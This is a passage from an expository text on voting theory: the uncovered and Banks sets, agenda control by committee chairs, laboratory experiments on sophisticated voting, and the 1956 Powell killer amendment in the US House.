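| x₅ | x₂ | x₁, x₃, x₄ |

The forecaster writes the majorities as a matrix D, with a 1 wherever the row option beats the column option and a 0 everywhere else. The matrix D² gives the number of two-step routes from each row to each column, so D + D² gives the total number of routes of one or two steps.

| D + D² | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
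| **x₂** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **x₃** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **x₄** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **x₅** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, x₂ loses to x₅ but has two routes to it, through x₃ and through x₄. The zeros on the diagonal don't matter, since no option has to beat itself. The only other zero is in the row for x₅, which can't reach x₁ in two steps. Option x₁ beats x₅ and also x₂, the only option x₅ beats, so x₁ covers x₅. The other four options are uncovered.

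### Why a covered option can't win

Miller showed in 1980 that sophisticated members using the amendment procedure never adopt a covered option. *The structure of the Banks set* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) gives a short proof, which we can restate using the Shepsle–Weingast shortcut.

Suppose e wins in some order. Then e beats every other option in the shortcut's sequence of entries. If some option c covered e, c would beat e and all those other entries. When the forecaster, working backwards, reached c, it would beat every entry written so far and take its own position. Then c would be one of the entries, so e would have to beat it, which is impossible because c beats e.

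In the five-option example, the forecaster can therefore rule out x₅ without knowing anything about the order.

### The Banks set

An uncovered option may still be unable to win under any voting order. Banks used chains to identify the options that can win. A *chain* is a set of options that we can list so that each one beats all those below it. We can extend a chain upward if some option outside it beats everything in it. The *Banks set* contains the top option of every chain that we can't extend upward, and these are exactly the options that sophisticated voters can adopt under some voting order.

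Every winner belongs to the set because the different options in the shortcut's sequence form a chain with the winner on top, where each option beats all those after it. We can't extend the chain, because an outside option that beat them all would already be in the sequence.

Every member of the set can win under some voting order. One such order ends with a chain that we can't extend, arranged from its top option to its bottom option, and puts all the other options before it. Each of these other options loses to something in the chain and therefore never gets its own position, so the chain's top option wins.

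The five-option example has a suitable chain for each uncovered option.

| Top option | Rest of the chain | Why nothing can go above it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | only x₃ beats x₁, and x₃ loses to x₂ |
| x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₅ beat x₂, but both lose to x₃ |
| x₃ | x₁ | x₂ and x₄ beat x₃, but both lose to x₁ |
| x₄ | x₃, x₅ | x₁ loses to x₃, and x₂ loses to x₅ |

So all four can win. Of the 120 possible orders, x₁ wins in 56, x₃ in 32, x₂ in 24 and x₄ in eight.

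The forecaster should apply the covering test only once, to the full list, including proposals that cannot win. Discarding such a proposal and testing again can exclude a possible winner. Here x₅ can never win, but without it x₂ covers x₄, because x₂ beats both x₄ and x₃, the only remaining option that x₄ beats. A second test would therefore exclude x₄, even though x₄ wins in eight orders of the full list. In all eight, x₅ enters last, which keeps x₂ from getting its own position.

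### An uncovered option that never wins

Banks also gives an example with nine options in which x₁ is uncovered but can't win in any of the 362,880 orders. Option x₁ beats x₂, x₇, x₈ and x₉ and loses to the other four. Option x₂ beats x₃, x₇, x₈ and x₉. The last three form a cycle, in which x₇ beats x₈, x₈ beats x₉ and x₉ beats x₇. Options x₄, x₅ and x₆ keep x₁ from winning.

| Option | Beats x₁, x₂ and | Loses to |
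|---|---|---|
| x₄ | x₇, x₈ | x₉ |
| x₅ | x₇, x₉ | x₈ |
| x₆ | x₈, x₉ | x₇ |

(The table leaves out these three options' results against each other and against x₃, because the argument doesn't need them.)

Option x₁ passes the two-step test. It reaches x₃ through x₂, x₄ through x₉, x₅ through x₈ and x₆ through x₇. But x₁ can win only if it is on top of a chain and no option outside the chain beats every option in it. A chain with x₁ on top can include only options that x₁ beats, and it can't include all of x₇, x₈ and x₉, because they form a cycle. If x₉ is missing, x₄ beats everything in the chain; if x₈ is missing, x₅ does; and if x₇ is missing, x₆ does. We can therefore extend every chain that has x₁ on top, so x₁ can't win.

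Reversing one majority, so that x₈ beats x₇, breaks the cycle. Then x₁, x₂, x₈, x₉ and x₇ form a chain that includes everything x₁ beats. No option beats all five, because such an option would cover x₁. So x₁ can now win, although the uncovered set is the same as before.

Miller and colleagues report that the uncovered set and the Banks set can differ only if the top cycle set has seven or more options. For most short agendas, the forecaster can therefore ignore the difference and get the exact answer from the matrix.

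For longer lists of options, Banks suggests an intermediate step. If the uncovered options divide into two groups and every option in the first beats every option in the second, nothing in the second can win. The forecaster then divides the first group in the same way until no further division is possible. If four or fewer options remain, all of them can win. If more than four remain, the forecaster has to look for chains.

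Miller and colleagues also prove that when there is no Condorcet winner, every option loses to at least one member of the Banks set. So whatever the members adopt, a majority would have preferred the result of some other voting order. If a floor majority can change the order, as it can in most of the parliaments Rasch surveyed, sophisticated members may have as much trouble agreeing on the order as on the options.

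### When the status quo comes last

In the standard procedure, the forecaster knows at least that the status quo enters last. Banks adapts the exact condition to this case by requiring the status quo to be at the bottom of the chain.

The status quo always holds the last position in the shortcut, so an option that loses to it can never get a position of its own. The forecaster can therefore cross out the status quo and everything that loses to it, then find the Banks set of the remaining options. If none remain, the status quo is a Condorcet winner and wins. If one remaining option beats all the others, it wins in every order the procedure allows.

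In the five-option example, any option could be the status quo.

| Status quo | Options that beat it | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₃ | x₃ |
| x₂ | x₁, x₅ | x₁ |
| x₃ | x₂, x₄ | x₂ |
| x₄ | x₁, x₂ | x₁ |
| x₅ | x₁, x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₃ or x₄ |

In four of the five cases, the forecaster can name the winner without knowing the rest of the order. If x₄ is the status quo, for example, x₁ and x₂ both beat it and are both in the Banks set of the full list, but only x₁ can win, because it beats x₂. If x₅ is the status quo, the three options that beat it form a cycle, so which of them wins depends on the order.

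### Where the bound doesn't apply

Sincere members can adopt a covered option. Suppose the five options enter in the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂, x₅.

| Vote | Contest | Sincere winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ against x₃ | x₃ |
| 2 | x₃ against x₄ | x₄ |
| 3 | x₄ against x₂ | x₂ |
| 4 | x₂ against x₅ | x₅ |

The members adopt x₅, which x₁ covers. With the same voting order, sophisticated members would adopt x₁. Working backwards, we start with x₅ in the last position. Then x₂ loses to x₅, x₄ beats x₅, x₃ loses to x₄, and x₁ beats both x₄ and x₅.

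Under sincere voting, x₅ wins in only six of the 120 orders, because it has to enter last and meet x₂, the only option it beats. But a forecaster who excludes x₅ is assuming that members look ahead, and should state that assumption in the forecast.

Under other procedures, a covered option can win even when members vote with foresight. One example is the successive procedure with the order x₅, x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁, where x₁ is the outcome if members reject the first four options. A majority prefers x₃ to x₁, so x₃ would pass if it came to a vote. Majorities also prefer x₄ to x₃ and x₂ to x₄, so each of those would pass if reached. Rejecting x₅ would therefore lead to x₂, and a majority prefers x₅ to x₂, so members adopt x₅ at the first vote. A majority prefers x₁ to x₅, but members can't vote on x₁ once x₅ has passed.

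Even a unanimous preference for one option over another may not rule out the less preferred one. If the three voters in the four-option example use the successive procedure with the order y, z, w, x, the same reasoning leads them to adopt y, although all three prefer x to y.

Under sophisticated voting on trees of two-way majority votes in general, the outcome must lie in the top cycle set. Osborne's proof is much like the one for a Condorcet winner. No alternative outside the set beats a member, so a side of a vote that leads to a member can lose only to a side that leads to another member.

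Every member of the top cycle set can also win under the successive procedure. To make a given member win, we put it first in the voting order, then list the rest of the set so that each option beats the next, and put the options outside the set last. When we work backwards from the last vote, each member of the set replaces the one after it as the winner, until the first one wins.

The gap between the two limits can be large. Osborne extends the four-option example to any number of options while keeping three voters. In each case, the top cycle set contains every option, but the Banks set contains only three. With 20 options, a forecaster who knows that the committee uses the amendment procedure can rule out 17, while one who knows only that it votes by a series of two-way choices can't rule out any.

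### How much the bound excludes

How useful the bound is depends on the kind of options. Suppose the town council can propose any budget for parks and libraries. McKelvey's theorem then implies that the top cycle set contains every possible budget. The uncovered set is much smaller.

The size of the uncovered set depends on the yolk. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest disc that touches every median line. McKelvey showed in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Miller's simulations suggest that a little more than two radii is usually enough. The uncovered set also lies within the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points, because for any point outside that area there is a point inside it that every voter prefers.

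The council's yolk is centred near 11 million for parks and 6.4 million for libraries, with a radius of about 3.4 million. McKelvey's bound therefore excludes any budget more than 13.6 million from the centre, including y, which is 16.1 million away. Budgets w and z are closer but lie outside the triangle formed by the three ideals, so only x remains a possible winner.

This is consistent with the earlier result that w and z can win, because that result assumes a list of only four budgets. All three voters would prefer spending 11 million on parks and 3 million on libraries to w, but that budget can't cover w unless someone proposes it. A forecaster should therefore use the geometric bound while the list is open and the actual list once it closes.

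Larger groups usually have smaller yolks. Miller cites a result by Craig Tovey that if voters' ideals are a random sample from a centred distribution, the expected radius of the yolk approaches zero as the number of voters grows. But when William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened calculated uncovered sets from the estimated positions of members of the US House, the sets were larger than they had expected. In a polarised House, the set lay towards the majority party rather than in the centre.

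The bound is of little use when members are only dividing money among themselves. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, cite earlier proofs that the uncovered set then contains every possible division. Penn (2006), in *The Banks Set in Infinite Spaces*, finds that with three members the Banks set also takes up essentially the whole space of divisions. But Dutta and colleagues show that both sets can be much smaller, and sometimes give very precise predictions, when members allocate a budget among projects that several of them value.

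These sets may also fail to narrow the outcome when there are many options and preferences have no structure. *Choosing from a large tournament* (Fey, 2008) studies the case where a fair coin toss decides which option in each pair wins a majority. As the number of options grows, the probability that the Banks set contains all of them approaches one. The uncovered set and the top cycle set are at least as large, so in that case they exclude nothing either.

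We can see roughly when this starts to matter by counting how often one option covers another. Option y covers x if y beats x and no other option both loses to x and beats y. With n options, the expected number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻², which is about 4.5 for ten options but only 0.14 for 30. So covering often excludes something from a list of ten, but it has at most about a one-in-seven chance of excluding anything from a list of 30.

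Some proposals are more popular than others, so real majorities don't behave like coin tosses. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, let the probability of winning vary from pair to pair and find that the uncovered set still tends to include every option in a long list, unless some results are close to certain. But their model keeps the pairs independent. In a legislature, the same members decide every pair, and someone who prefers a large budget to a medium one probably also prefers it to a small one. Saile and Suksompong cite simulations by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig in which most sets of this kind excluded far more options under more realistic models of preferences. The results for random majorities are therefore a poor guide to how many options a forecaster can rule out in a parliament.

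### Working out the Banks set

Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. The forecaster starts with any option and goes through the list once, adding each option that beats everything chosen so far. The last option chosen is in the set. *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (Hudry, 2004) shows that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the table of pairs.

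Deciding whether a particular option can win is harder. Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. A forecaster who finds a suitable chain can check it quickly, but it is hard to show that no such chain exists. According to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), computing the set is hard even with only five voters, so a small committee with a very long list of options could still be a problem.

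This rarely matters in practice. With 20 options, a chain below a given option can include at most the other 19, so a computer has at most 2¹⁹ (524,288) sets to check, which it can do quickly. The more likely problem for the forecaster is an error in one of the 190 pairwise majorities. As the nine-option example shows, one error can change whether an option belongs to the Banks set.

### When the chair chooses proposals during the voting

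So far the order has been unknown but fixed before the first vote. Sometimes a committee chair instead decides what to propose next after seeing each result.

Suppose a chair has to announce the whole agenda in advance. The current policy enters first, and the chair chooses the other options and their order. Osborne shows that the chair can get any option that the current policy doesn't cover. If the desired option beats the current policy, one vote between them is enough. If it beats some z that beats the current policy, the chair proposes the desired option first and z second. Members then know that keeping the current policy in the first vote would lead to z, so they choose the desired option.

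A chair who can adapt may do better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, here labelled A, B, C and D in the chair's order of preference. The chair makes the proposals but doesn't vote, and the three voters have these rankings.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
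| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and D, and D beats A and B. The current policy is D, which covers A. With a fixed agenda, the best outcome the chair can get is B, by proposing B and then C.

Now suppose there are three rounds, and the chair can choose each proposal after the previous vote. In the last round, the chair will propose the best policy that a majority prefers to the one then in place. That is C if D is in place, B if C is in place, and A if B is in place. Sophisticated voters can work this out in advance.

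The chair proposes C, then B, then A, and all three pass. At the first vote, accepting C leads to A, while rejecting it leaves D in place with two rounds to go, which leads to B. The later votes are also effectively between A and B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they support the chair every time. The committee ends up with A even though all three voters prefer D, the original policy, to A.

Ali and colleagues show when this works. A situation is *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer. If it is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite policy from any starting point. Otherwise, there is at least one starting point from which they can't get it. With a finite list of policies and no ties, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough.

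Being able to adapt can also hurt the chair. The working-paper version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), changes the majorities so that B beats A and D, A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. A chair who could commit to proposing A and then C would get A, because members would accept A to avoid C. But if D is still in place in the last round, a chair who can adapt will propose B instead of C, since both would pass and the chair prefers B. Members expect this, so they reject A, which B beats, and the result is B.

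Ali and colleagues find that policies with three or more independent dimensions are almost always manipulable, while those with one or two usually aren't. Adding money that the chair can distribute also makes a situation manipulable, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. This gives a chair a reason to combine a simple bill with other issues or local spending.

The result depends on having one person make all the proposals and on having a final round. In other models that Ali and colleagues cite, proposals can continue indefinitely and the chair has much less power. A budget that has to pass by a certain date fits their assumptions better than a policy the legislature can reopen at any time. If one person controls the proposals until such a deadline, the forecaster can't rely on the uncovered set and needs to find out what that person wants.

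## How people vote in laboratory committees

When the sincere and sophisticated predictions differ, the forecaster must judge which model fits the members. Real votes are hard to interpret because a member who supports an amendment may like it or may hope it will kill the bill. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), who studied vote trading in committees, point out that researchers can rarely identify legislators' true preferences and that legislators may also vote to build a reputation. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the preferences and lets people vote anonymously.

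### Paying people to have preferences

Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, traces the method to experimental economics. The experimenter fixes the rules in detail, pays participants according to the preferences the theory assumes, and avoids realistic labels that might bring in other motives. The experimenter knows that a participant who earns more if the group chooses x than if it chooses y has a reason to prefer x. Charles Plott began applying the method to committees in the early 1970s.

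*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise that shows how such payoffs lead the two models to different predictions. Seven voters decide whether to fund a highway and a school. Each project costs every voter $200 in tax and brings $300 to each voter who benefits from it. The net payoffs are as follows.

| Voters | Highway only | School only | Both | Neither |
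|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| 3 and 4 | $100 | –$200 | –$100 | $0 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | –$200 | $100 | –$100 | $0 |

In one of the agendas that Holt and Anderson use, a group of seven votes on a highway, then on a school, and finally between the approved projects and neither. In pairwise votes, funding the highway alone beats funding nothing by 4 to 3, funding both projects beats funding the highway alone by 5 to 2, and funding nothing beats funding both by 5 to 2. Voters who judge each question on its own merits therefore approve the highway by 4 to 3 and the school by 5 to 2, but then reject the two together by 5 to 2 and fund nothing.

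Sophisticated voters foresee that if they approve both projects, neither will be funded. If the highway has passed, voters 1 and 2 therefore oppose the school, even though they would benefit from it. The school fails by 4 to 3, and the highway alone survives the final vote. If the highway has failed, the school passes and survives the final vote. So the first vote is a choice between the highway alone and the school alone. Voters 1 and 2 earn $100 either way, so the theory doesn't predict which they choose, but the group funds exactly one project.

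Once the highway has passed, only voters 1 and 2 of the seven vote differently on the school under the two models, so only their votes can show which model fits. If just one of them looks ahead, the school still passes by 4 to 3 and the group ends up with neither project. If half the people in their position look ahead, independently of one another, both will do so in only a quarter of groups. The sincere model will therefore usually predict the group's decision correctly, even though half of these two voters' ballots are sophisticated.

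Holt and Anderson designed the exercise for teaching, and students work out through discussion how agendas and strategic voting can change the result. Researchers have used the same kind of setup to find out how often people vote strategically without prompting.

### An agenda for short-sighted voters

The early experiments grew out of a real decision. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe a large flying club that had to choose which aircraft to provide. Preliminary meetings had narrowed the options to a few hundred fleets, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about them. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences about the fleet, and they had a chance to shape the agenda.

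With so many possible fleets, members had to vote between sets of options. Plott and Levine modelled each member as applying one of several decision rules, with some probability of using each. They did not assume that members would work backwards from the last vote.

An agenda setter needs to know roughly how many people use each voting rule, because two short-sighted rules can lead to opposite results. Suppose the seven voters in the classroom game first decide whether to fund exactly one project or to limit the choice to "both" and "neither". If everyone votes for the side that contains their favourite option, "exactly one" wins by 5 to 2. If everyone votes against the side that contains their least favourite, "exactly one" loses by 5 to 2, and the group then chooses "neither" over "both".

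The experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. In an earlier working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) concluded from the club's vote and several series of experiments that the agenda's influence was systematic enough to model. This evidence concerns decisions as well as ballots, and it favours a model of short-sighted voters who use several rules over one in which everybody looks ahead. But it counts against the sophisticated model only where the two models predict different winners, and Plott and Levine said they did not yet know in what range of circumstances an agenda could control a group.

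One such circumstance is how much members can talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) notes that the agenda's influence was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation, and asks how far it extends beyond them. Conversation could help members see where a vote leads, which would favour the sophisticated prediction. But it could also let them make deals, which neither model allows for. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, one member sets the order of proposals, and others may support that member's proposals in return for a favour. Someone who does this votes against their own preference without looking ahead through the agenda, so an experimenter can't treat every insincere ballot as sophisticated.

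### Learning from earlier meetings

By the 1980s, formal theorists commonly assumed that decision makers, from legislators to school board members, voted in a sophisticated way. Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, found little evidence for this assumption and tested it in a series of experiments with a simplified agenda. Their results contradicted the claim that sophisticated voting is ubiquitous. A year earlier, Wilson and Pearson (1987), in *Evidence of sophisticated voting in a committee setting*, had reported that it occurs, so the remaining questions were how common it is and what encourages it.

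The sincere model can mispredict a group's decision even when many people vote sincerely. In the 99-member assembly, only ten of the 35 must look ahead to change the result from q to b. In the classroom game, both of the voters who matter must look ahead to change the result. The same rate of foresight can therefore favour either the sincere or the sophisticated prediction, depending on how close the votes are.

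Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees that met repeatedly and followed a fixed agenda of two-way votes. Participants voted short-sightedly at first and more strategically as they gained experience. To vary what participants knew, the experimenters sometimes announced how many voters had each set of preferences and sometimes kept the same preferences from one meeting to the next. Repeating the preferences did more to induce strategic voting than announcing the numbers.

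A member still has to do the backward induction, even though the numbers contain all the information needed to solve the voting tree.

Repetition makes the problem easier. Suppose the 99-member assembly votes sincerely at its first meeting and ends up with the status quo. The 35 now know that adopting a leads to q, the result they like least. They can safely vote for b next time without knowing how it would do against q, because the result can only be b or q, and neither is worse than what they got. In any cycle of three options, the members who have to switch rank the winner of the sincere first vote highest, its rival second and the remaining option lowest. Once they have seen that remaining option win, they risk nothing by switching.

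If the preferences change between meetings, participants can't use the last result in this way. They may learn that looking ahead helps, but they still have to work out each new agenda. Eckel and Holt's result fits this explanation, though it doesn't show whether participants learned to reason backwards or just stopped doing what had failed. The difference matters to a forecaster because people who have only learned to avoid a particular mistake may vote sincerely again on the next bill.

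The sincere model is the natural choice for predicting a committee's decision in early meetings, and the sophisticated model becomes more plausible as members gain experience with the same preferences. Eckel and Holt note that an agenda setter who knows whether members are short-sighted or strategic can control the final decision. For the cycle in the 99-member assembly, the results depend only on which option comes last.

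| Last option | Sincere result | Sophisticated result |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | q |
| b | b | a |
| q | q | b |

An agenda setter who wants the status quo to win should put q last if members are short-sighted, but a last if they are sophisticated. A setter who keeps using the order that worked at the first meeting will get b once enough members have learned to vote sophisticatedly.

*Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* shows that when participants know only their own payoffs, a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone likes it best. A participant who departs from the backward-induction solution in such an experiment isn't necessarily short-sighted.

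### Choosing the agenda as well as voting on it

People don't all act strategically, even when they know each other's preferences. In *Endogenous choice of amendment agendas* (Smirnov, 2009), three parties with publicly known preferences chose an amendment agenda for three policies and then voted. The strategic model explained the agenda choices of only 47% of voters, and the sincere model explained those of 26%.

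The preceding table shows how someone's choice of agenda can reveal what kind of voting they expect. Suppose the 35, who like a best, then b, then q, could choose the order. They should put a last if they expect sincere voting. If they expect sophisticated voting, they should put b last, because a majority then chooses a at the first vote to avoid b.

Caution can lead to the same choice. With a last, the 35 get their favourite under sincere voting but their least favourite under sophisticated voting. With b last, they get either their second choice or their favourite, so a party that has no idea how the others will vote might prefer it to avoid the worst result. An agenda choice that fits the strategic model may therefore come from a party that hasn't worked out what the others will do.

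Smirnov found that risk aversion could explain the choices of up to 56% of voters. James Enelow's 1981 model, in which members weigh the possible results of later votes by how likely they seem, explained up to 73% of the observed behaviour. The four figures add up to more than 100% because the same behaviour can fit several models. More flexible models tend to fit more behaviour, which is some reason to discount the highest figure.

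The percentages describe how individuals vote and don't establish which model best predicts the decisions of three-party committees. With three equal parties, a single party that votes differently can change the majority. A forecast that assumes all three are strategic depends on each relevant party fitting the model, which is much less likely than any one party fitting it.

### Why people don't look ahead

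An experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa suggests that many people don't work out the strategic vote, though some may understand it and reject it. In the experiment, which *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes, computers cast the other votes. To vote well, participants had to base their vote only on the situations in which it would be decisive. When everyone voted at the same time, 22% of participants did this, compared with 76% when they voted after the computers and could see whether their vote would decide the result.

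The other voters were computers, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of reasoning about a situation that hasn't happened yet, rather than concern for others' feelings or a wish to return favours. This wasn't an agenda experiment, so we shouldn't apply the percentages to amendments. But sophisticated voting requires similar reasoning, because at the first vote members have to imagine a final vote between two options, one of which they may be about to eliminate. A colleague who explains where each result would lead might make this easier, although Esponda and Vespa didn't test that.

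People who fail to vote strategically don't always vote sincerely. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this under instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Some supporters argue that the system is too complicated to manipulate, so people will rank honestly. In the laboratory, complexity did make strategic voting less common, but participants tended to adopt a rule of thumb rather than vote sincerely. If people do the same on a long agenda, the sincere and sophisticated predictions could both be wrong. This is also a reason to take seriously Plott and Levine's assumption that committee members use several short-sighted rules.

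Some evidence from other voting rules is encouraging for the sophisticated model. Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, observed strategic voting when participants chose among three options by plurality rule, including when majority preferences could form a cycle. They varied how much participants knew about the distribution of preferences and how much a participant's second choice was worth.

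The value of the second choice matters under an agenda too. The 35 in the assembly give up their vote for a to get b instead of q. They gain a lot by switching if b is worth nearly as much to them as a, but little if b is barely better than q. In that case, even a small chance that a could win the final vote could justify supporting it. The standard sophisticated model leaves this out because it uses only rankings and assumes that members know how the last vote will go.

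A one-stage plurality vote, however, can pose a problem of coordination rather than backward induction. Martinelli and Palfrey (2017), in *Communication and Information in Games of Collective Decision*, note that voting games often have many equilibria, which makes it hard for groups to reach the best one, or any at all. Someone who deserts a hopeless candidate has to guess how others will vote in the same round, while someone who votes against a favoured amendment has to predict how others will vote in later rounds. Herzberg and Wilson's results can therefore be consistent with Tyszler and Schram's. The agenda experiments should carry more weight for a fixed agenda, even though they are older.

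### Applying the results to a legislature

Laboratory results could be misleading about legislatures in either direction. Students playing for small sums have less reason to think hard than legislators deciding on a law, and they usually have less experience with the procedure. This suggests that legislators are more sophisticated voters than participants are in their first meeting.

Anonymity in laboratory committees lets experimenters study foresight without worrying about reputation, but it also removes one of the main reasons a legislator might decline to vote strategically. A participant who votes against a favoured option never has to explain the vote to constituents. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people can find the sophisticated vote than of whether politicians will be willing to cast it.

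In a small group, each vote is also more likely to change the result. In the classroom game, voter 1 or voter 2 can change it alone if the other is already looking ahead. A single member of a large assembly can rarely do so and has less reason to work through the tree, although a party leadership may do it for everyone. The agendas are short too, and with three options members have to foresee only one later vote. People who can manage that may fall back on a rule of thumb when the agenda is longer.

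Palfrey reports that in early committee experiments, the success of abstract theories varied with members' preferences and with procedural details such as who could make proposals and how members could amend them. A forecaster should therefore look for an experiment that resembles the committee in question instead of applying one average rate of sophisticated voting to all of them. Eckel and Holt's repeated meetings resemble a committee that considers the same bill every year with much the same members. If an amendment killed the bill last year, its supporters have had the kind of experience that made Eckel and Holt's participants vote more strategically. A newly formed committee voting on an unfamiliar issue more closely resembles the first meeting in those experiments, even if someone has circulated a list of where every member stands.

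## How legislators vote on amendments

A killer amendment puts a legislature in much the same position as the committees in the laboratory. Members vote on the amendment and then on the bill, and the predictions for sincere and sophisticated voting differ. Most of the disagreement about real cases arises because members' preferences, unlike their votes, are usually not recorded.

### Three conditions

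Finocchiaro and Jenkins define a killer amendment by three conditions: the bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill would beat the bill, and the status quo would beat the amended bill. These conditions form the same cycle as in the 99-member assembly. If the first condition fails, the bill would have lost without the amendment. If the second fails, the original bill is the Condorcet winner. If the third fails, the amended bill becomes law, so the amendment changed the bill without killing it.

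Sophisticated members should defeat any amendment that meets all three conditions, as the 35 in the assembly do when they vote against the amendment they favour. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that the second condition therefore depends partly on how members vote. A majority can prefer the amended bill and still vote the amendment down.

Researchers have offered two explanations for successful killer amendments. The first is that members may not know enough about each other to foresee that the amendment will defeat the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that this happens much in Congress, because party leaders and senior colleagues pass the information on. The second is that members foresee the defeat but vote for the amendment anyway, because they could not explain a vote against it to their constituents. The difference matters for a forecast because a warning from party leaders should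 give members the information they lack, but voting against an amendment for tactical reasons becomes harder as it gets more public attention.

If members vote sincerely and their preferences are single-peaked on one line, no killer amendment is possible, because majority preferences don't cycle. If some members vote strategically, a different kind of killer amendment is possible, in which opponents of any change vote to make the bill more radical, hoping that moderates will then vote against it. This seems to have happened in the Swiss vote on pensions. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal looked for this pattern in Congress and found little systematic evidence that it was frequent.

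### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill that, Time magazine reported, would have spent $1.6 billion on 300,000 schoolrooms over four years. Adam Clayton Powell Jr. of Harlem was the first Black member of Congress from New York, according to the House's *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and Powell moved to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

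On 5 July, the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). It then refused, by 262 to 158, to send the bill back to committee with instructions to substitute the Eisenhower administration's program (Voteview, *Vote 123*). Finally, it rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

Both votes that mattered were fairly close. The amendment would have failed by one vote if 17 of its supporters had opposed it, and the amended bill would have passed by two if 16 of its opponents had supported it.

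The political scientist William Riker made the episode famous as a case in which a majority wanted school aid but lost it to an amendment. *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended* (Mackie 2003), distinguishes two versions of Riker's account. In the first, either the House had a natural cycle or opponents of school aid voted strategically for the amendment to sink the bill. In the second, Riker drops the claim of a natural cycle, revises the estimates of members' preferences, and asks why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation did not vote against the amendment to save the aid. He answers that their constituents would not let them.

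Two votes are not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. The next table groups the six possible rankings of the amended bill (a), the original bill (b) and the status quo (q) by the voting record they produce. In the table, sophisticated members expect q to win if the amendment passes and b to win if it fails.

| Vote on the amendment | Vote on the amended bill | Rankings that fit | Prefers b or q? |
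|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a, q, b; or a, b, q if sincere | could be either |
| Yes | No | q, a, b; or q, b, a if sophisticated | q |
| No | Yes | b, a, q; or a, b, q if sophisticated | b |
| No | No | b, q, a; or q, b, a if sincere | could be either |

None of the four records shows whether the member voted sincerely. The last column is a bigger problem for Riker's case, because the first condition for a killer amendment is that a majority prefers b to q, and two of the records don't show which one the member prefers.

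The argument has mostly been about southern Democrats, who wanted neither desegregation nor, perhaps, federal money for schools. Riker assumed that a majority of them had supported the bill until Powell amended it, which puts them in the last row with the ranking b, q, a. Finocchiaro and Jenkins name three works that question this assumption: an article by Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour's *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* in 2001, and Mackie's book. If the critics are right, many of these members ranked the options q, b, a and would have voted against any version. The status quo could then have beaten both the original bill and the amended one. Both models of voting would predict what happened, so we couldn't use the most famous killer amendment to learn whether legislators look ahead.

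The tallies give a rough count of the votes in dispute. If all 194 members who voted for the amended bill would also have voted for the original, the original would have needed 16 more votes. These could only have come from members who voted no both times, since those who supported the amendment and then opposed the bill preferred the status quo under either reading. Each member who would have refused to fund segregated schools at all (the ranking a, q, b) raises that number by one. Riker's account therefore holds only if a fair number of southern members, though not all of them, would have voted for the original bill.

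Reports from the time don't help much. A few months before the vote, The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* said the administration's bill had seemed certain to pass quickly, but on 5 July the House declined to substitute that program. Time said Powell's amendment triggered the defeat, but in the same report also blamed conservative Republicans' basic opposition to federal aid.

The archives of the party leadership contain better evidence. Before an important vote, a party's whips privately ask its members how they intend to vote and sort them into "yes", "leaning yes", "undecided" and so on. In *Growing the Vote*, a study of these counts, Evans (2011) explains that they work only if members trust the leadership not to reveal their answers to opponents or voters. From 1955 to 1972 the House Democrats took about nine counts a year, and more than 70% of their questions concerned whole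 bills or broad policy, not amendments. This makes the counts useful for studying killer amendments, because the missing fact is usually how the bill would have fared without the amendment.

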